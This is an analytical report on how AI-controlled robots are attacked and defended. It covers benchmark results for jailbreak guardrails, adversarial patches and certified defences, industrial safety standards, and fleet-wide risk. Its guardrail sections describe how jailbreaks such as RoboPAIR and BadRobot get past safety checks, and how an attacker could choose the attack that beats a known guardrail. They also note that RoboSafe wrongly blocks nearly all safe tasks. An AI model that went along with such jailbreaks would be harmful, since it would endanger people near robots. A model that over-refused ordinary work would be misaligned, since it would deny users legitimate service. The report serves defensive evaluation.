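RoboGuard performed much worse in outside tests. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guardrails, one at a time, on the same simulated household robot, using 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones that covered dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. The researchers disguised the unsafe instructions with five attacks: three versions of BadRobot, RoboPAIR, and POEX, which adds a computed string of text to the request.

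The table gives averages over the five attacks, with GPT-4o as the planner. Two of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, are models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Each could check either the instruction or the plan, with or without a camera image. The table shows one text-only version of each.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Bypass rate | Hazard success rate | Guardrail's own time per safe task |
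|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 47.74% | – |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 80.47% | 35.55% | Practically zero |
| RoboGuard | The plan, against constraints for the scene | 82.05% | 23.85% | 7.59 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The instruction | 40.00% | 20.10% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | The plan | 38.04% | 19.62% | Under 1 s |
| MADRA | The instruction, debated by several language models | 22.08% | 13.41% | 9.72 s |
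| RoboSafe | Each action, against rules a language model writes | 7.24% | 5.75% | 22.81 s |

The bypass rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the guardrail never intervened. The hazard success rate is the share in which the harm happened in the simulator. The second is usually lower because the planner may refuse by itself, or the robot may fail to carry out the plan. The unguarded robot completed only 64.77% of its safe tasks, so failures in carrying out plans explain some of the gap between the two rates.

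RoboGuard's bypass rate makes it look nearly useless, but its hazard success rate shows that harm fell by half. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to replanning, which can steer the robot towards a safer plan after a rejection. That is hard to reconcile with their definition of a bypass, since a guardrail that never intervened can't have triggered any replanning. Perhaps they counted an episode as a bypass whenever some plan eventually got through.

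In the comparison, RoboGuard cut the share of episodes in which RoboPAIR caused harm from 49.66% to 29.35%. That is a reduction of about 41%, compared with 97% in RoboGuard's original tests against RoboPAIR. The different tasks probably explain much of the gap. The original tests used seven behaviours, such as driving into a person or blocking an exit, that closely match RoboGuard's three rules, and many of them depend on where the robot goes. Household dangers often depend on what the robot does with an object, which is harder to capture in a short list of constraints.

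A guardrail's average results also overstate its protection when the attacker can choose the attack. When EMBGuard read the instruction as text, it missed 7.72% of the BadRobot attacks that ask for action steps regardless of any refusal, but 64.65% of RoboPAIR's attacks. Llama Guard missed 14.77% of RoboPAIR's attacks, but 67.22% of attacks that reworded the request to sound harmless. An attacker who knew which guardrail a robot had could pick the published method that works best against it. With EMBGuard, this would raise the hazard success rate from an average of 19.72% to 35.35%. Running both guardrails together might close some of these gaps, but it would also produce the false alarms of both.

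These results came from existing attacks. RoboPAIR refined its requests against the planner, and POEX computed its attack text on a different, smaller model. Wang and colleagues don't describe adapting any attack to the guardrails, so the hazard rates are better read as a minimum for a determined attacker.

The planner is also old, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and several generations of models have replaced it. The team repeated the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from 2025, and found a similar pattern, with harm in 41.91% of episodes without a guardrail and 23.70% with RoboGuard. With MADRA, however, harm rose from 13.41% of episodes under GPT-4o to 24.60% under DeepSeek-V3.2, so a guardrail's score with one planner may not carry over to another. A 2026 planner might refuse more of the attacks or carry out more of the ones it accepts.

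### The price of blocking

RoboSafe has the best defence figures in the table, but it also blocked 91.00% of the safe instructions. The robot completed only 11.33% of its safe tasks. A simple way to measure whether a guardrail can tell danger from ordinary work is to subtract one blocking rate from the other:

$$J = (1 - b) - f$$

Here *b* is the bypass rate and *f* is the share of safe instructions that the guardrail wrongly blocks. A guardrail that blocks at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. RoboSafe intervened in 92.76% of attacked episodes and 91.00% of safe ones, so its score is about 0.02. Wang and colleagues attribute RoboSafe's strong defence to checking every action just before the robot carries it out, but the false alarms suggest a simpler explanation, that it stops nearly everything.

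Llama Guard scores about 0.57 when it reads only the text of the instruction, blocking 60.00% of the attacks and 2.68% of the safe instructions. When it checked the plan instead, it blocked slightly fewer attacks and its false alarm rate rose to 21.67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a list of low-level actions looks more dangerous out of context. For example, a plan for cutting bread includes picking up a knife.

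EMBGuard's plan check similarly raised false alarms on 31.10% of safe instructions. With this check, the robot completed 45.82% of its safe tasks, nearly a third fewer than an unguarded robot. With AgentSpec, it completed 63.76%, almost as many as without a guard, but AgentSpec also stopped the least harm.

RoboGuard adds several seconds to each task, which the owner of a household robot might accept, but a delay that long before every movement would be unworkable for a VLA that acts several times a second. Tasks took 2.77 times as long on average with RoboGuard, and 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe. A guardrail that watches individual actions may also intervene only when the robot is halfway through its plan and has had time to do damage.

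### Why a picture made detection worse

Adding the robot's camera image made both Llama Guard and EMBGuard miss more attacks, with both planners and at both stages. This is surprising because an image should help a guardrail recognize dangers that depend on context, such as a candle beside a curtain. When EMBGuard checked GPT-4o's plans, adding the image raised its bypass rate from 38.04% to 66.23% and harm from 19.62% to 31.15%.

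Wang and colleagues think the image weakens the warning in the text. Most of the picture shows an ordinary kitchen, which may make the model more likely to answer "safe". False alarms also fell, from 31.10% to 19.40%, which is consistent with this explanation.

The score *J* suggests that the guardrail not only became more lenient, which could be reversed by making it stricter, but also got worse at its job. *J* fell from 0.31 to 0.14 for EMBGuard's plan check and from 0.34 to 0.22 for Llama Guard's. This isn't proof, because changing how strict a guardrail is can also change *J*, but the image doesn't seem to help here.

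Nobody had tampered with these images. An attacker who can place a sign or a patch in the camera's view would have a second way to influence a guardrail that uses images. A text-only guardrail avoids that risk, but it can't detect that the "black brick" in the text is a lithium battery. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the text more weight or checking the text and images against each other, but they didn't test either idea.

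### Training a robot to avoid accidents

A VLA may have no written plan for a guardrail to read, so some researchers build caution into the model itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a model to complete household tasks while keeping its unsafe behaviour below a limit:

$$\max_{\theta} \; J_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} c_i(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq b_i$$

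*θ* stands for the model's learned numbers, and *J* labelled "task" is its expected reward for doing the job. The cost *c* is 1 when the robot does something unsafe of type *i* and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the limit for that type. The full version gives less weight to later steps. During training, a penalty grows while the costs are over the limit. With the fixed penalty of ordinary training, the designer would have to guess how large to make it.

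The unsafe behaviour includes getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, knocking over fragile objects and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. In simulated tasks that involve finding and fetching an object, the total "cost" per task, which measures this behaviour, was 43.4 for a model trained only to succeed and 8.1 with safety training, which is still far from zero. The safety training did not reduce ordinary performance here, as the success rate rose slightly from 60.5% to 63.7%.

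Zhang and colleagues set out to evaluate the model on ordinary hazards (new scenes, unusual conditions, rare events and tasks that are impossible to finish), but not against an attacker. Good results on such tests wouldn't show that the model can withstand attack, because the formula limits the average cost. A policy can satisfy that limit and still fail badly in the rare situation that an attacker would choose.

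*VLSA* (2025) makes a related criticism, that this kind of training treats safety as a goal to optimise and leaves nothing to enforce a hard limit while the robot is working. *ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to improve the training by estimating from camera images where the robot can still stay safe, rewarding progress only inside that region, and training the robot to recover near its edge. It reports 57% lower safety costs than SafeVLA on average and somewhat higher task success, but the safety costs still measure accidents, not attacks.

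Progress is slower than with chatbots partly because robots are expensive to train in this way. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that trying out unsafe behaviour has different consequences when the model controls a machine. A robot arm that makes a mistake in training may break something, whereas a chatbot would only produce a bad sentence.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training shows a model attacks while it is learning, so that it comes to ignore them. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied it to the part of OpenVLA that processes images. They computed a stream of adversarial patches and retrained that part on images with and without them:

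$$\min_{E} \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\| E(v) - E_0(v) \|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\| E(v_{\text{patch}}) - E_0(v) \|^2\right]$$

*E* is the retrained image processor, *E₀* is the original, and *v* is a camera image. The first term keeps *E*'s output for a normal image the same as *E₀*'s. The second moves *E*'s output for a patched image towards *E₀*'s output for the same scene without the patch.

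In the LIBERO simulator, the team's own patch made the original OpenVLA fail every task. After retraining, the failure rate was 39.4% on tasks testing spatial relations, but still 91.2% on the long tasks. Some of those failures would have happened without the patch. By the measure used earlier, the patch still ruined about a quarter of the would-be successes on the spatial tasks and more than four fifths on the long ones. When there was no patch, retraining raised the average failure rate by only about 1.5 percentage points.

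The retrained model also resisted two older kinds of patch that it hadn't seen in training, though one of them still caused failures in 78% of tasks on average. This suggests that the model learned something more general than one pattern, but its resistance isn't guaranteed. It is also unclear from the main text whether Xu and colleagues computed new patches against the retrained model for the final test. If they reused patches made for the original model, an attacker who targeted the retrained one directly would probably do better.

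### A guarantee that covers small patches

Certified robustness means having a proof about every attack of a given kind, not just test results for some of them. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers such a proof for adversarial patches up to a fixed size. The method covers one part of the camera image at a time with a blank mask. The masks overlap enough that at least one must hide the whole patch, wherever it is.

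Because it is unknown which mask hides the patch, the robot covers the image with one mask, computes a movement, and then recomputes it with each of the other masks added in turn. If none of the second masks changes the movement much, the robot carries out the first movement. One of those second masks must have hidden the patch completely, so the first movement must be close to one the model would have computed with the patch hidden.

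The proof holds even if the attacker knows all of this, sees the model's internals and recomputes the patch at every step. No other defence in this section offers as strong a guarantee against an attacker who adapts. But the guarantee applies only if the patch fits within the size limit in each camera's view, so it does not cover two separate patches or one large poster. It also ensures only that the movement is close to what the model would have done without the patch, which does not help if the model would have done something dangerous anyway, such as handing a baby a knife.

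In simulation, π0.5 with the defence completed 90.75% of tasks under attack, and 76.5% with a certificate for every step. The results were much weaker on a real arm, where π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with no adversarial patch, 4 with the patch, and 6 with the patch and the defence. The two extra successes with the defence could easily be luck, and only 3 of the 6 had a certificate for every step.

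Lu and colleagues set the consistency check so that up to half of runs with no attacker present could fail to be certified. A looser setting would certify more runs but give a weaker guarantee for each. With 64 masks, the number they used in some tests, the model must run at least 65 times to accept a single movement, and far more if the first masks don't pass. When no mask passes, the robot continues with an uncertified movement. A designer could make it stop instead, but then an attacker could stop the robot with a patch that keeps the check from passing.

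*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends randomized smoothing to models whose output can be sorted into distinct commands, such as those for a service robot. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. This can guarantee that a small enough change to the input won't alter that answer. A printed patch usually changes its part of the image too much for the guarantee to apply, so the method seems better suited to faint disturbances.

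### What a robot maker says it does

Google DeepMind describes layers of safety for the Gemini Robotics models it introduced in 2025. The model is supposed to recognise dangerous requests, and conventional controls to limit collisions and force. The company tests the first layer with ASIMOV, its own set of questions about whether a situation or action is dangerous. Some of the questions are based on hospital injury reports.

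Both the claims and the test come from the company itself. ASIMOV is useful for testing whether a model knows that bleach and ammonia shouldn't be mixed. That knowledge is necessary, but RoboHarm showed that it isn't enough.

The guardrail comparison didn't test any robot maker's own safeguards. Its six guardrails came from published research and, in the case of Llama Guard, from Meta. To support its claims, a maker could give outside testers a robot with its safeguards switched on, tell them how those safeguards work, and publish how many harmful tasks they got the robot to complete and how many ordinary ones it refused.

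## Can a robot stay safe after its AI has been fooled?

A robot with an easily fooled model can still be safe if separate machinery limits what the robot can do. If an attacker completely reprogrammed a welding arm behind a locked fence, the arm still couldn't reach anyone outside the fence. Factories have worked this way for decades, which is the best reason to think that high attack success rates may not lead to many injuries. The approach works well against collisions and crushing, as long as the attacker can't also tamper with the separate machinery. It does much less to prevent harm that depends on what the robot is holding, and it is hard to apply to a robot that can't safely stop.

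### Stops, fences and limits

In 2025, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, got its first major revision since 2011. One part covers the robot and the other its installation. Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the old edition required just a few safety functions of a robot, while the new one requires more than 20. She has chaired an ISO group on robot safety and works for the robot arm maker Universal Robots.

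The best-known function is the emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button. A protective stop is automatic and happens, for example, when someone opens a gate or interrupts a light beam. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions and lists several newer functions. One monitors the robot's speed against a limit, and another limits how far the robot can travel while stopping. An installation can meet the standard without a fence if laser scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions protect people instead.

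The 2025 edition requires the safety functions of most robots to reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Robots can meet a lower level if their arm weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. The machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions notes that the required level for whole installations now varies with the function.

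Performance levels measure the average rate of failures such as a relay wearing out, but an attacker who has the password to a safety controller can cause a failure at any time. The new edition therefore also requires makers to assess cyber threats, which the 2011 edition didn't mention, and to add measures such as user authentication and encryption if they find a risk.

### How much distance a robot needs

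With speed-and-separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch. The distance it has to keep is

$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The person walks towards the robot at speed *v_h*, and the robot moves towards the person at *v_r*. *T_r* is the time the system takes to react, *T_s* is the time the robot then takes to stop, and *S_s* is how far it travels while stopping. *C* allows for the part of a body that can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Z_d* and *Z_r* allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the formula used to be in a separate technical specification and is now a binding part of the standard.

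Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 s to stop. The person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 s. The arm covers 0.10 m while the system reacts and 0.15 m while it brakes. The total is 0.89 m, before adding the safety margins *C*, *Z_d* and *Z_r*.

Published figures vary a lot with the assumptions. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m, before sensor margins, for a UR10e moving at 5 m/s. But the lower figure is based on the assumption that the arm can stop from that speed in 0.1 s while travelling only 5 cm. Braking at a constant rate over that time would take 25 cm, which raises the total to about 0.44 m.

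The 1.6 m/s in the worked example is a standard walking speed. If the person ran at 3 m/s, the arm would need 1.45 m. If an attacker slowed the computer so that it took 0.5 s to react to a walking person, the arm would need 1.93 m. Bricher and Müller (2025) point out in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* that safety standards require the worst-case reaction time for this reason. But the worst case that engineers measure usually doesn't include sabotage.

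Bricher and Müller also describe a drawback of ordinary laser scanners, which can't tell a person from any other moving object. This helps against an attacker, because a scanner that stops the robot for anything within range has no image classifier to fool with a patch, although a laser or a mirror might still deceive it. They replaced the scanner with a camera and learned models that locate people's body parts, which cut the time an arm needed for its task by up to 15%. They say the result is not a certified safety system. If robot makers adopt such models to save time, they will bring back the weakness that a separate safety system was supposed to avoid.

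### A simple controller behind a complex one

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to a robot that has to keep moving. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a VLA, normally drives the robot. A monitor checks each of its commands, and a much simpler controller, which engineers have verified, takes over when a command would lead somewhere dangerous. The monitor follows the rule

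$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{AI}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{AI}}) \in R \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the robot's current state, *u* is the command it carries out, and *F* predicts the state at the next check. *R* is the set of states from which the backup controller can still keep the robot safe.

For example, a cart with a top speed of 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs up to 0.25 m to stop. The monitor checks it every 0.1 s, and the cart can travel 0.1 m between checks. If the AI is driving at full speed towards a wall, the monitor has to take over and brake once the cart is within 0.35 m of the wall. If the threshold were 0.30 m, the cart could be just outside it at one check and only about 0.20 m from the wall at the next, too close to stop in time.

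The cart starts in a recoverable state, and every command that the monitor accepts leaves it in one, so it never hits the wall. This argument doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, so it holds even if an attacker writes every command. None of the guardrails in the previous section could guarantee safety in that case. But the argument holds only if *x* is the cart's true state, *F* describes the brakes and the floor correctly, and nobody has altered the monitor.

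### Slowing down near a limit

Switching abruptly to the brakes is crude, and a robot working beside people might do it all day. A control barrier function instead tightens the speed limit gradually. The designer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, and requires

$$\dot{h} \geq -\gamma\,h$$

The dot means rate of change, and *γ* is a rate constant. If *h* is the distance *d* to a person who is standing still, minus a minimum distance *d_min*, the rule becomes a cap on how fast the robot may approach:

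$$v \leq \gamma\,(d - d_{\min})$$

With a limit of 0.5 m and a rate constant of 1 per second, the robot's approach speed is capped at 0.4 m/s when a person is 0.9 m away. At 0.6 m the cap is 0.1 m/s, and at 0.5 m the robot can't approach at all.

Now suppose an attacker makes the sensor read 0.3 m too far. The person is still 0.9 m away, but the software uses 1.2 m and allows 0.7 m/s. If the error persists, a robot that moves as fast as the cap allows crosses the real limit after about 0.85 s and keeps going until it is 0.2 m from the person. The barrier works as designed throughout, but it enforces the limit in the wrong place. With an error of more than 0.5 m, it would allow contact. The extra speed equals the rate constant times the error, so a robot tuned to brake late loses more protection from the same false reading.

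In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) built a barrier that accounts more realistically for people moving. Their *h* is the closest the person and the robot would get if the robot began an emergency stop now, minus a margin. The software recalculates *h* 500 times a second. If it can't find a command that satisfies the barrier, it brakes the robot as hard as the motors allow.

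They tested the method on a UR10e in a laboratory and in simulation, using recorded movements of people. In 15,000 simulated seconds, an arm with conventional separation monitoring completed only 41 laps of its task because it kept slowing and stopping. An arm with a basic barrier completed 994 laps but strayed from its path to avoid people, which could make it hit something else in a real factory. A second version of the barrier, which can also slow the arm along its path, strayed 63% less on average. These results show that a barrier can save a lot of time compared with a plain stop, but they provide little evidence about attacks because nobody tried to deceive the sensors.

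### Keeping the attacker out of the safety system

Parma and colleagues ran their software through ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, on a Linux computer. Cameras with pose-recognition software tracked people, and a radar sensor provided a second measurement of the operator's position. This setup is normal for a research prototype, but an attacker with root access to the computer could delete the barrier. The mathematical guarantee therefore applies when the AI has been fooled, but not when the computer itself has been hijacked.

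A safety-rated function should do better because it runs on separate hardware, but that separation can fail too. Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) makes wheeled robots that carry loads around factories. Each has a safety controller, a small computer that stops the robot when its laser scanner detects something too close. MiR's *PSA-007* reports that robots shipped before June 2020 had default passwords on this controller. Someone on the robot's internal network could use the password to disable the emergency stop, and a second flaw could let an attacker join that network by Wi-Fi.

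NVD's *CVE-2020-10276* adds that the password was easy to find in manuals and that the sabotage would be hard to notice, because the robot would still navigate normally. MiR gave later robots unique passwords and told owners of older ones to change theirs. This was a flaw in a commercial product rather than a known attack, but this kind of flaw defeats the argument for separate machinery. A performance level calculated from the parts' failure rates would have been the same with or without the default password.

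The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 addresses part of this. Hartmann and colleagues report that it requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings, and checksums that reveal when a settings file has changed. A checksum alone detects accidental damage well, but an attacker who can rewrite the settings may also be able to recalculate the checksum. A button wired to cut power to the motors directly has no settings to rewrite, so it is harder to defeat from a distance, but someone has to be near enough to press it.

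### Dangers that distance and force can't describe

In the RoboHarm tests, models controlling a robot arm accepted instructions to pour bleach and ammonia into the same cup. The movement can be slow and gentle, well inside the permitted workspace and with nobody within two metres, so every safety function described above would allow it. Changing the settings would not help, because pouring bleach produces the same positions, speeds and forces as pouring water from a bottle of the same shape and weight. Any rule based only on those quantities has to allow both or forbid both. The same problem arises when a robot hands someone a knife or a wooden spoon.

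Preventing this kind of harm requires knowing what the objects are. RoboGuard can write rules about objects, but only if its map is right. An owner can also lock the bleach away from the robot, which works regardless of what the AI does. Locking things away is practical in a factory, where someone decides in advance what the robot will handle, but less so in a kitchen.

Force limits depend on a similar assumption. Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch people as long as the contact stays below a pain threshold for that part of the body. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how to turn the threshold into a speed limit using the energy of the impact:

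$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}}$$

*F_max* is the largest permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *m_r* and *m_h* are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. With made-up but plausible values of 140 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre, 10 kg and 40 kg, the robot may move at up to about 0.31 m/s, and an impact at that speed delivers about 0.4 joules.

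A padded gripper pressing with 140 newtons over one square centimetre might cause pain. A knife point pressing equally hard over one square millimetre exerts a hundred times the pressure and would probably pierce the skin. The standard accounts for this with limits on pressure as well as force for 29 regions of the body, and it recommends rounded edges and soft surfaces. An engineer planning to install a robot that holds a knife would have to slow the arm a great deal or keep people away.

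The engineer's force limit may be unsafe if the robot later picks up a knife. The 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether an arm is safe beside people depends on its tool, its workpiece and its task. This is sensible for a factory arm that does one job, but a general-purpose robot that follows spoken requests has no fixed tool or task to assess, and an attacker can make it pick up the most dangerous object within reach. Unless a separate sensor identifies what is in the gripper, the force limit will stay at the level the engineer set for a blunt tool.

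### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe because its brakes hold it in place, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting power to a walking humanoid may cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If the centre of mass of a 40-kilogram robot drops by 0.6 m, the fall releases about 235 joules, roughly 600 times the energy of the permitted impact in the example above. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but that part would still be far above a pain threshold.

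A humanoid could instead stop walking and keep balancing, or crouch before switching off. Both require working motors, balance sensors and control software. A researcher gained root access to the computer that controls walking on the Unitree G1, and an attacker with that access may be able to interfere with all three. A safe stop for a humanoid therefore needs a separate, trustworthy balance controller, which is much harder to build and verify than a switch.

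Progress has been slow. Speaking at an industry event, Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the industry lacked even a basic red-button stop, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. Four-legged robots are easier to stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the manual for a commercial robot dog, describes a stop button and tells users to allow about a metre for the robot to stop on flat ground.

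The standard meant to fill this gap is ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It was a working draft in June 2025 and has since become a committee draft, which national experts review before a wider vote. Novanta, a company in the working group, describes a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so publication before mid-2028 seems unlikely.

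Even the finished standard won't cover a humanoid in someone's home. According to ISO, the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person entirely controls, and hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and bases. ISO 10218 also excludes household products. ISO is revising another standard, for personal care robots, but a policy researcher argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the proposal sets no limits or test methods.

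### When stopping is what the attacker wants

Safety functions stop the robot when safety is uncertain, so an attacker can exploit them to keep it from working, much as false warnings exploit a cautious planner. In the barrier example, an error of 0.4 m in the other direction would make a person at 0.9 m appear to be at the limit, and the robot would not move closer. An attacker could also stop the robot by standing beside the arm or repeatedly interrupting a light curtain.

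When a factory arm stops, production is lost, and staff can usually find the culprit. A stopped robot does more harm if someone depends on it, for example to fetch medicine, or if it is blocking a fire exit. Requiring two sensors to agree before a stop has the same drawback here as in a car. Slowing down when the sensors disagree, and stopping only if the disagreement lasts, would reduce false stops and missed stops but eliminate neither. If people are within the robot's reach, the design should favour stopping.

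### How much protection survives

The table compares four machines after an attacker has fooled the AI, and after the attacker has also taken over the main computer. The ratings are judgements based on the designs, not test results.

| Robot | Safe state | Protection with a fooled AI | Protection with a hijacked main computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced arm | Motors off | Nearly complete for people outside the fence | Nearly complete, if the gate switch and stop button cut the power directly |
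| Collaborative arm | Motors off | Good against impacts, with the tool the engineer planned for | Good only if the safety controller and its settings are out of reach |
| Home humanoid | Balanced and still, or lying down | Limited: weak motors and a working balance controller help | Very little; cutting the power may drop the robot on someone |
| Driverless car | Stopped out of traffic | Partial, if a separate system can brake for obstacles | Depends on a second computer that can steer and brake |

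A fenced arm's safety comes mostly from the fence, which no software can remove. The fence doesn't protect the product, which a hijacked arm could spoil without anyone noticing, or a technician who has to work inside. The technician relies on a monitored speed limit of 250 mm/s and a hand-held switch that stops the arm when released, so their situation is closer to working beside a collaborative arm.

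A car's brakes can override a fooled driving model, but the safest place to stop may be several hundred metres away, and getting there takes steering and some knowledge of the road. If the backup computer uses the same lidar as the main one, a laser attack can deceive both. An ordinary car with a driver is better protected because the driver can look out of the window and press the brake pedal.

The home humanoid fares worst largely because it has to balance on two legs among people who have no safety training. A maker could partly avoid this problem by mounting the arms on a wide, heavy wheeled base. The robot could then cut its own power without falling over, which would give it much of the protection of a collaborative arm. However, it couldn't climb stairs, and it could still hand someone the wrong bottle.

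## What does weak robustness mean for where robots can be deployed?

Weak robustness is a good reason to keep unsupervised general-purpose robots out of homes, but not to remove a welding arm from its fenced cell. This is true even if both robots run the same easily fooled model, because the risk depends mostly on who can reach the robot, what they would gain, the worst physical harm it can do, who is nearby, how fast someone can stop and repair it, and how many other robots share the flaw.

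### What sets the risk

Where a robot can be deployed depends first on who can reach it, because an attacker without access can't do much to it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker on a network or nearby could use 79.1% of the flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database. An owner can reduce this exposure by keeping the robot off the internet, but a robot that serves customers in a shop by taking spoken orders has to let strangers reach it.

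Few people would gain anything from making a stranger's robot drop a cup, but a burglar would gain from controlling one that can unlock the front door. An extortionist would gain from disabling thousands of a company's robots and demanding payment to restart them. The attacker's potential gain is also the factor most likely to change while the robot stays the same. For example, a delivery robot becomes a better target once it starts carrying medicines.

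Because an attacker can choose how the robot moves, a designer has to consider the most harmful movement its body allows. A robot vacuum can film a bedroom but is unlikely to break a bone, while an arm strong enough to lift an adult out of bed is strong enough to injure one. The risk also depends on who is in the room, since a sleeping child can't press the stop button as a trained technician could.

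A stop button can end an attack on one robot within seconds, if someone is there to press it. Only fixing the flaw protects other robots that share it. That can take hours if the flaw is on the maker's servers, but it may never happen on a robot whose owner ignores updates.

### Ten thousand robots and one flaw

Suppose a company runs 10,000 robots around the clock, and each has a dangerous fault once every 100,000 hours on average, independently of the others. The fleet then averages one fault every 10 hours. The chance of two or more in the same hour is about 0.5%, so a small team on call can cope.

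One exploit for the software they share can affect all 10,000 at once. Ordinary faults would take 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, to reach the same total. How many robots an attack reaches before the company cuts it off is roughly

$$n = \min(N,\; r\,t)$$

*N* is the size of the fleet, *r* is how many robots the attacker can reach per minute, and *t* is how many minutes the company takes to respond. An attacker who has broken into the maker's servers and can reach 200 robots a minute would get 6,000 if the company takes half an hour to respond, but 1,000 if it takes five minutes. Someone walking down a street with a Bluetooth device would reach far fewer.

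A good safety record doesn't put a useful limit on the risk of a fleet-wide attack. In one year, the company's 10,000 robots operate for a total of 87.6 million robot-hours. If a type of random fault never occurs in that time, the company can be 95% confident that it happens less than about once per 29 million robot-hours. But a fleet-wide attack would make all the robots fail together, so the company has only one year of evidence about such attacks, rather than 10,000. At the same level of confidence, a year without an attack rules out only rates above about three a year.

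Even that weak limit depends on attacks arriving at a steady rate, which they don't. A fleet can go years without an attack, then face several in a week after someone publishes the key its robots share.

### Four deployments

The table applies these factors to four cases. The entries are judgements based on how the machines work and where people use them.

| Deployment | Who can reach it | Worst plausible result | Who can stop it | Robots sharing the flaw |
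|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory arm | Someone who gets into the company's network | Spoiled products, or injury to a technician inside the fence | Anyone at the gate or stop button | Often dozens on one site |
| Home humanoid | Anyone in earshot or radio range, or in the maker's servers | Fire, poisoning, or a fall onto a child | The owner, if awake and nearby | Every unit of that model |
| Police or military robot dog | An opponent who has prepared for it | A robot that spies on its own side, or shoots if armed | The operator, unless locked out | The force's own fleet and other buyers' |
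| Robotaxi fleet | Anyone on the street, or a hacker in the control centre | Many crashes at once, or blocked roads across a city | Remote staff, though a stop in traffic is itself risky | The whole fleet |

The factory arm can stay where it is. An attack would mostly cost its owner money, unless people's safety depends on the product. For example, a hijacked arm that leaves bolts loose on brake parts could hurt drivers months later, so a separate machine should check the bolts.

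Nearly every factor is unfavourable for the home humanoid. On present evidence, a maker shouldn't sell one to work unsupervised around children, with knives and a stove within reach. A narrower product is easier to defend, such as a robot with weak motors, a wheeled base, a short list of tasks and a switch that cuts its power overnight. Many humanoids already depend on a remote human operator, who might notice strange behaviour, but the operator's control link gives attackers another way in.

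Whether to deploy the robot dog depends on who might attack it. An ordinary burglar won't prepare for a police robot, but an organised gang or an army might. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., one of the flaws found in the Vision 60 in 2026 let a modified app join a live session unnoticed. Police can still reasonably send an unarmed dog to look at a suspected bomb if they assume that someone else may see the video and that the robot may stop working. Nobody should mount a weapon on a robot while strangers can join its control link.

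A taxi company can tolerate attacks on single cars, much as it tolerates vandalism, if its passengers can get out safely. An attack on the whole fleet is a much bigger concern. The company could design its control centre so that no one there can steer every car at once, and release each software update to 1% of the fleet first. But gradual updates delay urgent repairs, and an attacker would want to control any faster route kept for emergencies.

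### What researchers and industry recommend

In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue for layered guardrails that take context into account, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), senior author George Pappas gives the example that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not.

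The article proposes three defences: explicit rules in the model's standing instructions, checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes safety information. Robey says shutting a robot down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks, but robots with AI need more layers of defence.

Of the three, the software checks have the best evidence, including the tests of RoboGuard, which Robey and Ravichandran helped build. Written rules are probably the weakest against a determined attacker, since a jailbreak can make the model ignore them. The proposal is more useful for deciding how to build a robot than where to allow one. Penn Engineering's account includes no standard of robustness that a robot should meet before it is sold.

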